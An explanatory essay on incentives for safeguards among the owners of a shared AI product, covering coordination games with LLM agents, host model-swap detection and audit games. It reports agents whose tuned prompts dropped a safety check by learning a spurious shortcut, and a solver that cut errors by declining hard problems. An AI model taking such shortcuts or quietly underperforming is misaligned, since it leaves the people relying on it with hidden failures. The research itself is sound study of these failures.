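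Some of the highest efforts came from models that probably didn't understand the game. Small models such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-1B chose efforts of 9.9 or more, but they also chose nearly the maximum in a game where the group did best by taking nothing from a shared pool. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models fail to tell the games apart and fall back on extreme choices. Several larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B, chose efforts between 6.1 and 9.5. An agent that always makes the maximum effort would be a good partner in a weakest-link system, but relying on one that does so by accident is risky.

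The number of players, which ranged from 6 to 20 in the weakest-link game, made no clear difference, but that estimate pools all six games and could hide an effect in this one. Size might also matter less here than among people because the same model controls every player. The players tend to reason alike, so if one settles on 10, the rest probably will too. The owners of a real stack, however, may run different models with different instructions. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) studied another kind of game, in which players had to reach a target together and received feedback only on the group's combined result. It reports that larger groups did worse whether the players were people or language models, and that the decline was often steeper for the models. Some people, but none of the models, helped by sticking to one guess for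 a whole game, which left fewer players who had to adjust.

Kumar and colleagues also had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game produced slightly more accurate reports, but their reports were of lower quality on average and tended to be less complete, although the link with completeness weakened in a further check. High effort in the game is therefore not a reliable sign that a model will do every part of a job well.

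In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) obtained very different results from a minimum-effort game with two small models. Neither model ever reached the best outcome with its original instructions. Malenfant then tried two ways of improving the instructions so that agents would earn more for themselves. In GEPA, a model reviews its past games and scores, then rewrites its prompt. CREDIT, Malenfant's own method, builds up cooperative behaviour in stages. The table gives averages over three runs.

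| Model | Instructions | Reached the best outcome | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 0% | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | GEPA | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | CREDIT | 33% | 1.00 |
| OLMo-7B | Original | 0% | −0.99 |
| OLMo-7B | GEPA | 99.5% | 1.98 |
| OLMo-7B | CREDIT | 65% | 1.40 |

Judging by the payoffs, the best outcome was probably worth 2 and shared low effort 0.50. If so, GEPA led Qwen3-4B to the low-effort equilibrium in every run and OLMo-7B to the high-effort one, though both were trying to increase their own payoff. With its original instructions, OLMo-7B did worse than if all its agents had made little effort, presumably because some agents lost payoff on effort that others didn't match. The 33% for Qwen3-4B under CREDIT comes from one run that always succeeded and two that never did.

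Qwen3-4B had chosen almost the maximum in Kumar and colleagues' version of the game. A model's behaviour in one such test is therefore weak evidence of what it will do under different instructions and payoffs.

### Agents that can warn each other

Malenfant's main experiment is closer to the work of a safeguard. Each agent must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Before choosing, it can either earn 0.35 by answering an easy question or pay 0.10 to find out which option is unsafe for another agent and post a warning. Each agent gets 0.15 for a correct final choice, and another 0.50 if the whole team chooses correctly.

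Suppose two agents each need the other's warning. Each earns 0.55 if both check and 0.35 if neither does. An agent that checks alone loses 0.10, while its partner earns 0.50. Both checking and neither checking are equilibria, but an agent should check only if it thinks the probability that its partner will check is above 0.90. In a team of ten, that probability would have to be almost 0.99 for each of the other nine.

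The table shows the results for pairs of agents running some of the most capable models in the experiment.

| Model | Agents that paid to check | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 22% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44% | 20% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 0% |
| Random valid choices | 56% | 12% |

Eight of the 14 open-weight models never succeeded. Muse Spark and Fable 5 broke the required answer format more than half the time, so not every failure was a decision to save money. But in a real stack, a warning that the next program can't read is not much better than no warning.

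Malenfant also varied the cost of checking. At a cost of 0.20, two agents that both check still earn more than two that don't, but each could earn a little more by leaving the checking to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol still checked 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked 53% of the time. At 0.40, even joint checking is no longer worthwhile, and the rates fell to 4% and 13%. Both models responded to the cost much as a company would, but cooperated somewhat more than self-interest required.

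In a separate test, the partners were scripted to always do their part, and Malenfant varied the agent's share of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol began to check at almost exactly the share where checking became profitable. Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases where it would have earned more by not checking, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. It had checked only 27% of the time with a partner that was free to choose. Doubt about whether that partner would do its part may explain some of the gap, but the two tests also differed in other ways. So two owners with identical costs and stakes could put in very different amounts of effort because they run different models.

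Tuning an agent for good results can remove the safeguard. After GEPA rewrote the instructions for Muse Spark's agents, their teams succeeded every time, but their checking rate fell to 0.3%. In the training cases, the unsafe option always looked the most valuable, and the agents had learned to avoid whichever option looked most valuable. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when the least valuable option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. Muse Spark agents with CREDIT instructions kept checking and succeeded in all three settings. A shop that tunes its refund agent on past fraud could make the same mistake if all the known thieves had asked for large refunds. The agent might stop calling the card check for small refunds, and the shop's losses wouldn't change until thieves began to ask for less.

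## What owners can see of one another's safeguards

In the experiments with people, many groups ended at low effort because their members doubted one another. If owners can see each other's safeguards, some of that doubt goes away. But they can also see when another owner's safeguards are weak, and they may then put less effort into their own.

### Choosing one after another

Suppose A, B and C choose their efforts in that order, and each sees what the earlier owners have done. C matches the lower of the two efforts it sees, up to 0.69, the most it is willing to make. B can work this out, so it knows that C will match any effort up to 0.69. A knows how both will react, so it chooses 0.69 and the others do the same.

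When the three choose at the same time, they can get stuck at 0.30 because no owner gains by moving up alone. When they choose in turn, A can move up first and let the others see it. If A chooses 0.69, B and C keep 3.61 and 1.53 by following, but only 1.99 and 1.09 by staying at 0.30. Varian shows that choosing in turn leaves only the best equilibrium, whoever goes first.

But seeing A's effort doesn't make C's safeguard cheaper. If A chose 2.30, C would still stop at 0.69, so A has no reason to exceed 0.69. The chance of a safe outcome stays at 0.50, below the optimal 0.73. The result also requires that A can't secretly withdraw its effort after the others have seen it, and that A trusts the others to act in their own interest.

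When efforts add up, letting one owner see another's effort before choosing its own can make the system less safe. Suppose A and B are the only owners and their safeguards share a route. If they choose at the same time, A puts in 2.30 and the chance of a safe outcome is 0.90. If A goes first, it can put in nothing and leave B to put in 1.61. A then keeps 8 instead of 6.70, but the chance of a safe outcome falls to 0.80. If B goes first, it puts in nothing and A still puts in 2.30, so the chance stays at 0.90. Varian finds that choosing in turn never makes such a system more reliable, and advises letting the owner with less to gain per unit of cost go first.

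### How visibility makes incentives cheaper

Winter (2006), in *Co-location and Incentives*, asks how much a company must pay a team to make an effort when the company can see only whether the whole project succeeds. Suppose the appliance shop promises the builder and the payment operator a bonus for every quarter without fraud. The probability of a quarter without fraud is 1 if both maintain their safeguards, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.25 if neither does. Maintaining a safeguard costs its owner 1.

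If the builder expects the operator to do its part, its own work raises the probability of the bonus from 0.5 to 1. That is worth the cost of 1 if the bonus is at least 2. The same goes for the operator, so the shop pays 4 in total. But with these bonuses, both doing nothing is also an equilibrium. Each then gets 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 on average, whereas one who worked alone would get 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0.

To rule out this bad equilibrium, the shop has to make the work worthwhile for one owner even if the other does nothing. Working alone, that owner raises the probability only from 0.25 to 0.5, so it needs a bonus of 4. The other owner can then count on the first owner's work and needs a bonus of only 2, which brings the total to 6. The two owners are identical but get different bonuses, a pattern Winter described in an earlier paper.

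Now suppose the operator can see whether the builder has done its work before deciding whether to do its own. The operator still needs a bonus of 2, and with that bonus it works only if the builder has worked. A builder that neglects its safeguard therefore loses the operator's effort too, and the probability falls from 1 to 0.25. A bonus of 1.33 is enough to get the builder to work, since 0.75 × 1.33 = 1.

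| What the owners see | Builder's bonus | Operator's bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the shop trusts them to choose the good equilibrium | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Nothing, and the shop rules out the bad equilibrium | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| The operator sees the builder's effort | 1.33 | 2 | 3.33 |

At exactly these bonuses, the owners are indifferent. If the shop pays slightly more in the last case, the only equilibrium is for both to work. The fair comparison is therefore with 6, so visibility saves the shop almost half the cost.

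Winter also finds that an owner doesn't have to see what every other owner does. With a third owner whose neglect also halves the probability of success, bonuses of 1.14, 1.33 and 2, a total of 4.48, are enough if each owner sees all those before it. The same bonuses are enough if each sees only the owner just before it, because neglect by the first leads the second to stop working, and the third sees that. If the operator sees the builder's effort only half of the time, the builder needs a bonus of 1.60, which is still less than 2.

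All of this depends on the efforts being complements. Suppose instead that two suppliers filter the same messages. Each catches 90% of attacks if it works and 50% if it slacks, and their misses are independent. Together they stop 99% if both work, 95% if only one does and 75% if neither does. If a supplier sees the other slacking, its own effort adds 20 percentage points instead of 4, so it has more reason to work. Being seen therefore doesn't discourage either supplier from slacking, and each needs a bonus of 25 for an effort that costs 1, whatever they can see of each other's work. The published version of Winter's article, *Transparency and incentives among peers* (2010), concludes that teams work better when their members handle different stages of one product than when they all do the same job. The shop would benefit more from showing the builder's work to the payment operator than from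 showing one filter supplier's work to another.

Li and Xiong reach a similar result in *Incentives in Networked Teams* for teams whose members see each other's preparation before they decide whether to keep going. Only the number of active members matters for incentives with substitutes, but with complements it also matters who sees whom. The best network is a flat team if a member's total pay rises with each extra connection, and a hierarchy if it falls.

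### When low effort is visible

Suppose A loses some of its engineers and its effort drops from 0.69 to 0.30. If B and C can see this, they have reason to drop to 0.30 too, which saves B 0.79 and C 1.97. In a strict weakest-link system, their cuts do no immediate harm, because A's safeguard already limits the chance of a safe outcome to 0.26. But after A hires new engineers, the chance stays at 0.26 until B and C also restore their effort. If attackers instead pick a route at random, B and C's cuts immediately lower the chance of a safe outcome from 0.42 to 0.26.

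*See No Evil* (Steiger and Zultan, 2011) tested both effects of visibility in groups of four students who decided in turn whether to contribute to a joint project. Some students saw no earlier decisions, some saw only the one just before theirs, and others saw all of them. In one version of the game, contributing paid off only if everyone else contributed too, much as in a weakest-link system. In the other, contributing always cost a player more than it returned, though the group gained. Each condition had 16 groups, which played 12 rounds.

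| Share who contributed | Saw nothing | Saw the previous player | Saw all earlier players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only if all contribute, rounds 1–6 | 62% | 69% | 57% |
| Pays only if all contribute, rounds 7–12 | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| Never pays for the player, all rounds | 50% | 59% | 47% |
| Never pays for the player, last round | 30% | 48% | 20% |

In the version closest to a weakest-link system, visibility helped only after a few rounds. At first, full visibility was if anything harmful, because players who saw someone hold back did the same. Then the students who had held back learned that if they contributed, others would too.

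When contributing was never profitable, players who went first contributed more if others could see them. The third and fourth players contributed less when they saw everything than when they saw nothing, because they were more likely to have seen somebody hold back. Letting players see only the previous player avoided much of this drop and still encouraged the early players. The overall differences between the three conditions in that version were mostly not significant, so the evidence for limiting what people see is weaker than the evidence for letting them see something.

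### False alarms and hidden costs

Owners may see one another's safeguards only through an imperfect signal, such as a monthly test. Suppose B thinks there is a 0.85 chance that A is maintaining its safeguard. The test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not A is doing its job. If A fails the test, the chance that it was doing its job after all is

(0.85 × 0.10) / (0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90) ≈ 0.39

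If matched effort is worth twice its cost, B should make the effort only when the chance that A is also making it is above 0.50. So B cuts back, even though A was doing nothing wrong in almost two out of five cases. If A notices, it may cut back too.

An error-prone signal can also weaken incentives. In the example with the bonuses, the builder works because the operator would stop if the builder didn't. But an operator that is certain the builder works will treat a bad test result as a false alarm and carry on, so the builder can neglect its safeguard without consequence. A threat to stop based on an error-prone signal is credible only if the operator has some doubt about the builder. A signal that is sometimes missing but never wrong doesn't have this problem, which is why an occasional look still lowers the bonuses in Winter's model.

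People may cope with noise better than this reasoning suggests. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports an experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in the short run by not cooperating. Players sustained cooperation whether they saw past choices exactly, through a noisy signal shown to both, or through noisy signals shown privately to each, but they used different strategies in the three cases.

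Owners may also want to know each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg give an example in which two participants' costs range from 0 to 1 but tend to be low. If each knows only its own cost, the expected level of the public good is 0.33 in the best equilibrium. If they announce their costs honestly beforehand, it rises to 0.50. In their model, if one participant's costs become more likely to be high, the other contributes less as well.

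An owner who can see how much effort the others make has less need to know their costs. The last owner to choose only has to match the lowest effort it sees, up to its own limit, and doesn't need to know the reason for that level. Owners who choose earlier still have to guess how much effort later owners will make. This is a reason to let the owner with the most expensive safeguard go first, since the others can then match its effort without wasting any of their own.

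### Experiments with visible effort

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations*, tested whether seeing one another's choices helps a group escape from low effort. Four students played the employees of a firm and chose how many hours to work hard, from 0 to 40 in steps of ten. A player lost 50 points for each additional ten hours. If all four put in ten more hours, each received 60 points under a low bonus and 100 under a high one. After each round, some groups saw all four choices and others saw only the lowest. The 39 groups, in Barcelona and Cleveland, each played 30 rounds.

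About half the groups played the first ten rounds with the low bonus, which usually drove effort down, and then switched to the high one. In the round after the switch, the lowest effort in a group rose by about the same amount whether players saw all four choices or only the minimum. It then kept rising in the groups that saw all four choices but soon levelled off in the others.

The difference came mainly from the leaders, the players whose effort was above the group's minimum. Leaders tended to cut back while waiting for others, but they cut back 75% more, on average, when they saw only the minimum. A leader who sees an unchanged minimum can't tell whether one of the other players is still holding back or all three are. If only one is, it may be worth waiting another round. Brandts and Cooper therefore advise managers to publicise attempts at improvement even if they haven't yet succeeded.

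The other groups started with the high bonus and moved to the low one after 20 rounds. Effort hardly fell in either condition, so there was little decline for visibility to prevent. In Van Huyck and colleagues' much larger groups, which saw only the lowest choice, effort did collapse when it became costly again.

The appliance shop should probably show its suppliers every supplier's result from the latest test, not only the worst safeguard's. If the builder and the filter supplier have improved but the payment operator hasn't, the worst result will be the same as before, and both may give up if that is all they see. The full list would show them that only one supplier is still behind. But if the operator, like C, is already doing all it is willing to do, seeing the list won't lead it to do more.

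In the experiment by Brandts and Cooper, players saw each other's choices only after the round. Deck and Nikiforakis (2011), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, let some players see others' choices during the round. Groups of six started each round at an effort of 1 and had 60 seconds to move anywhere between 1 and 7. Only the choice at the end of the minute counted. Matched effort was worth 2.5 times its cost. During the minute, some players saw everybody's current choice, others saw only the choices of the two players next to them in a circle, and the rest saw none. Everyone learned the final choices after each round. Each condition had ten groups, and each group played ten rounds.

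| What players saw while choosing | Groups that reached 7 | Average lowest effort, last five rounds | Average effort above the group's minimum, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 of 10 | 3.3 | 8.1 |
| Two neighbours | 4 of 10 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Everyone | 8 of 10 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

When players could see everyone's choices, most groups reached the best outcome. In the two groups that didn't, a single player seems to have lowered the effort shortly before time ran out. Seeing only two neighbours' choices reduced wasted effort but did not reliably raise the lowest choice. Deck and Nikiforakis explain this with a second kind of doubt. A player who sees a neighbour at 7 can't tell whether the players on the neighbour's far side are also at 7 or the neighbour is only trying to encourage them.

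This seems to contradict Steiger and Zultan, whose groups did as well when each player saw only the previous player as when each saw all the earlier ones. An important difference is that their players made final decisions one after another. A player who saw a contribution could infer that the earlier players had probably contributed too, because contributing made sense only if they had. In the circle, nobody went first and everyone could still change their mind. So if an owner can see only one or two others, it helps if those owners have already committed themselves.

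The evidence is mixed on whether letting people see every choice afterwards reduces coordination failure. Deck and Nikiforakis count two earlier studies in which it did, including Brandts and Cooper's, and two in which it did not. It may also matter whether people see a group's history before they join, as it did for the newcomers in Weber's growing groups.

### What each owner of an AI product sees

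The players in these experiments saw effort itself, as a number. The owners of an AI product usually see only some of its results. In the refund example, assuming that the developer also serves the model through its own service, the picture might look like this:

| Owner | What it can see | What it can't see unless somebody tells it |
|---|---|---|
| Application builder | Customer accounts, whole conversations, the filter's verdicts | How the filter reached a verdict, changes to the model's settings |
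| Filter supplier | The messages that the builder sends to it | Whether the builder acted on a warning |
| Model developer | Prompts and replies, requests per access key | Which shopper wrote a message, whether a refund was fraudulent |
| Payment operator | Refunds, cards, later complaints | The conversation that led to a refund |

None of the owners in the table sees how many engineers another owner assigns to its safeguard. The builder may know the most, but it finds out about a stolen account only after the operator or the customer reports it. The operator can't tell an injected command from a legitimate request unless the builder shares its logs.

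The builder also decides how much the developer can learn about individual users. If the builder sends all its customers' messages with one access key, thousands of shoppers look like a single account to the developer. Somebody who spends a week testing hidden commands then shows up as a few strange messages among many ordinary ones, and the developer can't block that person without blocking the shop. If the builder attaches a separate code for each shopper, the developer can see that the strange messages came from the same person without learning anyone's name.

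Privacy protections can make past attacks harder to find. Under zero data retention, a provider does not store the messages it processes. This limits what a thief could steal, but the provider can't search old messages when somebody discovers a new kind of attack. Only the builder can then find out whether the attack has already happened, and only if it kept its own logs.

Hosts can also change how a model behaves without telling the builder. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, examined hosts that offer two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, through the marketplace OpenRouter. Hosts choose how random the model's replies are, whether to penalise repetition and whether to add their own system prompt, usually without documenting these choices. Of the 36 services it classified, ten ran heavily compressed weights, documented adding their own system prompt or ignored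 the builder's setting for randomness. A builder that tests its assistant on one host and then moves to another may therefore have a somewhat different system from the one it tested.

Even a builder that checks for errors cannot see some failures. *The Benchmark Gap*, by the model-hosting company Fireworks AI, describes a surge in demand on the launch day of Kimi K2.5, when a misconfigured gateway returned empty replies marked as successful instead of error messages. Customers' programs therefore never retried. If a content filter failed in this way, and the builder's program treated an empty reply as no objection, every message would get through.

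### Is the host running the right model?

A builder that rents an open-weight model from a host may get a different one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the main possibilities: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant. A host might make the switch to save money or by mistake. The builder's tests of the model's safety training may then no longer apply.

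The swap is hardest to notice if the host replaces only some of the replies. *API-TAIL* is a test for this. The builder sends 200 prompts to the host and runs its own copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each reply is to that model. A reply consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the surprise of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Each reply receives the score

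z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / (standard deviation of the surprise)

An honest host's settings tend to shift the scores of all replies together, so the test finds the degree of randomness at which the batch's scores add up to about zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the host if there are more than the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

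On 26 services that appeared honest, the test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. To see how well the test catches cheating, its developers mixed real replies from cheaper models into replies from the advertised one. With 10% of the replies replaced, the test caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substituted replies came from an earlier release of the same model, taken from the model developer's own platform. When the requests resembled those of ordinary users, it never caught a 10% swap of this kind, even with 400 prompts. Two older tests, adapted to allow for the same honest settings, caught no 10% swaps in the main comparison with 200 requests.

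A flagged host may still be innocent. Suppose one host in 20 replaces 10% of its replies, and the builder tests hosts with ordinary requests. With the main substitutes in the study and the highest false-alarm rates it found, about 95% of flagged Qwen hosts would be cheating, but only 43% of flagged Gemma hosts. Nearly all the difference comes from the false-alarm rates, which were at most 0.2% for Qwen and 6.9% for Gemma. A builder could repeat the test before accusing a host, since 200 requests cost less than 16 cents. But if an honest host's unusual settings caused the first alarm, they may well cause a second.

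This study used artificial cheating hosts, so it doesn't estimate how many real hosts swap models. The test also needs a copy of the weights, which a builder doesn't have for a closed model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many other audit methods need access to a model's internal activity or to records of its computation, which hosted services don't provide. Its method uses only the summaries of a model's reasoning that a service returns.

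### Moonshot's checks on other hosts

A host can also run the right weights badly. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies host them. Moonshot acknowledged in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that performance differed between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it. Its verifier sends a host the same 4,000 requests that Moonshot has run on its own service, according to SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*. It then compares the two sets of responses on when the model calls a tool and whether the call has the right form.

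vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what the verifier found when an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all in the correct form. On vLLM, it made 248, of which 218 were correct. The model itself was not the problem. vLLM left out a marker that tells the model to begin its reply, garbled some empty messages, and rejected calls with slightly unusual labels.

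Moonshot's engineers corrected the files that they publish with the model, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. In the final test, 1,007 of the model's 1,325 calls were correct. Some of the remaining errors are more worrying for safety, because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service has a component, the Enforcer, that prevents this, but vLLM had no equivalent at the time. In the refund example, the assistant might try to call the payment tool in a conversation where the builder had deliberately left it out. A builder who had seen the model behave correctly on Moonshot's service could easily have mistaken the host's safeguard for a property of the model.

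Moonshot AI later found that such differences were widespread. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the complaints about the company's models to hosts or users who chose the wrong settings for randomness. Moonshot's newer verifier has six parts, which cover settings, images, long answers, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also lets hosts test new models before release, and plans a public leaderboard to encourage them to put accuracy first.

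There is some evidence that hosts improve once others can compare them. After OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published scores for different hosts. Willison (2025) notes in an update to *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that Groq and Microsoft's Azure had both raised their scores to 93.3%, level with the best. Google's service was at 83.3% and Amazon's at 80.0%. ndurner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon's results also improved later. The hosts might have fixed these problems anyway, since new models often run badly in their first weeks.

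Competition probably explains more of this than the mechanism in Winter's model. Two hosts of the same model are rivals, and they improve because customers can see the scores and leave, not because the other host is working harder. The owners within one stack face less of this pressure, since the shop's customers see only the finished assistant. The scores also cover only part of what a builder needs to know. None of the six parts of Moonshot's verifier tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, so a host could do well on the leaderboard after removing a safety filter.

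## Auditing between owners

Owners can learn some things about each other's safeguards for free. To learn the rest, they need an audit, which is a deliberate, costly check of a safeguard by someone other than the people who run it. For example, the appliance shop's builder could hire a tester to request refunds to the wrong card and see whether the payment operator still enforces its card rule. The builder won't pay for such a test every day, so the operator may be tempted to neglect the rule and hope nobody checks.

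### The inspection game

Suppose neglecting the card rule saves the operator 3 a month, and getting caught costs it 30 in penalties and lost business. If the builder audits with probability a, the operator gains 3 − 30a on average from neglect. This gain is zero at an audit rate of 10%, where the operator is indifferent, and positive only at lower rates.

Suppose an audit lowers the builder's payoff by 2, and catching the operator raises it by 8 because the operator then repairs the rule before thieves find the gap. Each cell of the table gives the operator's gain, then the builder's gain from the audit.

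| | Builder audits | Builder doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator neglects the rule | −27, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Operator maintains the rule | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

None of the four cells is an equilibrium. If the operator is sure to neglect the rule, the builder audits, and the operator would do better to maintain it. But if the operator is sure to maintain it, the builder saves its money, and neglect pays again. In the only equilibrium, both act unpredictably, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, derive the two rates for thieves and inspectors:

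audit rate = gain from neglect / penalty = 3/30 = 10%

rate of neglect = cost of an audit / reward for catching neglect = 2/8 = 25%

Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs.

| Change | Audit rate | Rate of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% |
| Penalty rises from 30 to 60 | 5% | 25% |
| Neglect saves 6 instead of 3 | 20% | 25% |
| An audit costs 1 instead of 2 | 10% | 12.5% |
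| Catching neglect is worth 4 instead of 8 | 10% | 50% |

Doubling the penalty halves the number of audits and leaves the rate of neglect unchanged. A larger penalty makes the operator more careful at first, but the builder then finds less neglect and audits less often, until neglect is as common as before. To reduce neglect, the owners would have to make audits cheaper or more rewarding for whoever carries them out.

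This result assumes that the builder decides each month whether an audit is worthwhile. If a contract bound it to audit 11% of the time, the operator would never neglect the rule, and the audits would cost only 0.22 a month on average. A larger penalty would then be useful, since with a penalty of 60, an audit rate of 5.5% would be enough. But the builder would be paying for audits that never find anything, and would be tempted to skip them.

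Language models can play the same game. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to send an answer for an expensive review. Their version adds a cost for auditing an answer that turns out to be sound. Between companies, this could be the ill will that a needless audit causes. If that cost is 4 for the builder, the operator's rate of neglect becomes

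(2 + 4) / (8 + 4) = 50%

Agarwal and colleagues also allow for audit errors. Suppose an audit catches neglect 80% of the time but wrongly fails a careful operator 10% of the time. Neglect then raises the chance of failing an audit by only 70 percentage points, so the builder must audit at a rate of 3 / (0.70 × 30), or about 14%, to keep the operator indifferent between care and neglect.

Models that learn gradually may never settle at the equilibrium rates, because fewer errors lead to fewer audits, which lead to more errors. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a controller switch between eight reward schemes while they trained two copies of a small coding model, a solver to write programs and an auditor to find bugs in them. The share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29% with the controller, but stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards. Much of the improvement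 came from the solver learning to decline hard problems. On a separate set of 400 problems, it submitted fewer wrong programs than a solver trained with simple fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run. Companies would find this remedy hard to copy, since they can't renegotiate their contracts every time an auditor starts checking less.

### What people do when penalties rise

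Rauhut and Junker tested the theory on 196 people in Leipzig. Participants could steal from each other, gaining 5 per theft. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could pay 5 to check on them and earned 10 for catching a theft. Everyone played 15 rounds with a penalty of 6 and 15 with a penalty of 25, changing partners every round. Some played the low-penalty rounds first, and others the high-penalty rounds.

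Raising the penalty reduced both inspection and theft, and theft fell more. According to the formulas, inspections should have dropped from 83% to 20% and theft should have stayed at 50%. Participants inspected less and stole more than predicted when the penalty was low, and inspected more and stole less than predicted when it was high.

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the other half of the theory by raising inspectors' rewards in an experiment with 200 people. The theory predicts that theft will fall and inspections will stay the same. Theft did fall, but inspections rose. In both experiments, people responded to the other side's payoffs, as the theory predicts, but also to their own, which should have no effect in equilibrium.

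A larger penalty in a supplier's contract is therefore likely to make the supplier more careful, but it is also likely to make the customer's staff audit less. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not fully strategic. If so, punishment may work less well on AI agents that calculate precisely, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Malenfant's tests.

### Which owner to audit

If one of n owners has a weak safeguard and an auditor picks k owners at random, the chance of finding the weak one is k/n. In the refund example, auditing two of the six owners would find it one time in three.

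The odds are much worse if two of the six owners are equally weak. Two random audits have a 0.60 probability of finding at least one of them, but only a 1/15 probability (about 0.07) of finding both. In a weakest-link system, repairing just one makes the product no safer, so an auditor that finds a weak safeguard has reason to keep looking.

A rota would cover all six owners in three rounds of two audits, whereas three rounds of random picks would miss a single weak owner 30% of the time. But an owner that has just been audited on a rota knows it won't be audited again for a while. Adding a few surprise audits to the rota may help.

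Audits meant to deter neglect should target the owner with the most to gain from it. Suppose A, B and C have agreed to put in the optimal 1.32 units of effort each. A and B have no reason to do less as long as the others keep to the agreement, since each would be willing to do more. But C would gain 0.81 by dropping back to 0.69 units. So A and B need to audit only C, and with a penalty of 30, an audit rate of 2.7% would be enough.

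The audit rate is so low because the penalty is large compared with what C would save. If C's only penalty were returning the 1.20 that A and B paid it for the extra effort, they would have to audit C more than two-thirds of the time.

This kind of targeting requires the auditor to know which owner is most tempted, which isn't always the one with the most expensive safeguard.

### When owners can already see each other

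Owners' free observation of each other's work can replace some audits, even if they never report what they see. Gershkov and Winter (2014), in *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, study a company whose team members work one after another and sometimes see what earlier members did. The company can also buy an error-prone audit of each member. They find that when efforts are complements, the more the members see of each other's work, the less the company spends on auditing every member except the last.

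The earlier example with bonuses shows why. Work costs the builder and the payment operator 1 each, and the chance of a quarter without fraud is 1, 0.5 or 0.25 if both, one or neither of them works. Suppose the shop can now buy an audit that is right 80% of the time. The cheapest contract pays a bonus only if there was no fraud and the audit was favourable. Its expected cost is

πP / (πP − (1 − π)Q)

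where π is the accuracy of the audit, P is the chance of success if everyone works, and Q is the chance if this owner doesn't. Having no audit is the same as having one that is right half the time.

| Owner | Expected bonus without an audit | With an audit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, if the operator can't see its work | 2.00 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| Builder, if the operator can see its work | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
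| Operator, in either case | 2.00 | 1.14 | 0.86 |

If an audit costs 0.50, the shop should audit both owners when the operator can't see the builder's work, and only the operator when it can. A builder needs little further incentive if it knows that the operator will respond to its neglect by stopping work too. Nobody works after the operator, so only an audit can give it a similar incentive. Gershkov and Winter prove that if a company audits one member, it should also audit everyone who works later.

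When efforts are substitutes, as with the two filter suppliers, letting the owners observe each other doesn't discourage neglect, so it can't replace audits. The shop should audit both suppliers as if they couldn't see each other.

Gershkov and Winter assume that the company commits to its audits in advance, which avoids the problem of the inspection game. They also assume that the workers settle on the equilibrium in which everyone works. Camboni and Porcellacchia (2023), in *Monitoring Team Members*, ask how a company can get its workers to work even if they don't trust each other. They find that it should audit some workers more closely than others, even if all are identical.

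Suppose the builder and the operator decide at the same time and neither trusts the other. Without audits, the shop has to pay 6 to rule out the bad equilibrium, as in Winter's example. If the shop audits only the builder, it can pay the builder 1.67 for every favourable audit, whether or not fraud occurred. The builder then works whatever it expects the operator to do. The operator knows this, so a bonus of 2 is enough to make the operator work too.

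| Owners audited | Expected bonuses | Total if each audit costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| One | 3.33 | 4.33 |
| Both | 2.48 | 4.48 |

The first audit saves 2.67 because it settles both owners' doubts, and the second saves only 0.86. If each audit costs 1, the shop does best to audit just one owner, and it doesn't matter which.

The audited party might welcome this. In Camboni and Porcellacchia's model, workers who are easier to monitor can move into better-paid positions, so each tries to be more transparent than the rest. This competition eliminates the gains they hoped for, leaving them with the same low payoffs as workers who trust each other. Suppliers that compete to collect security certificates could end up in a similar position.

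### Who pays for an audit

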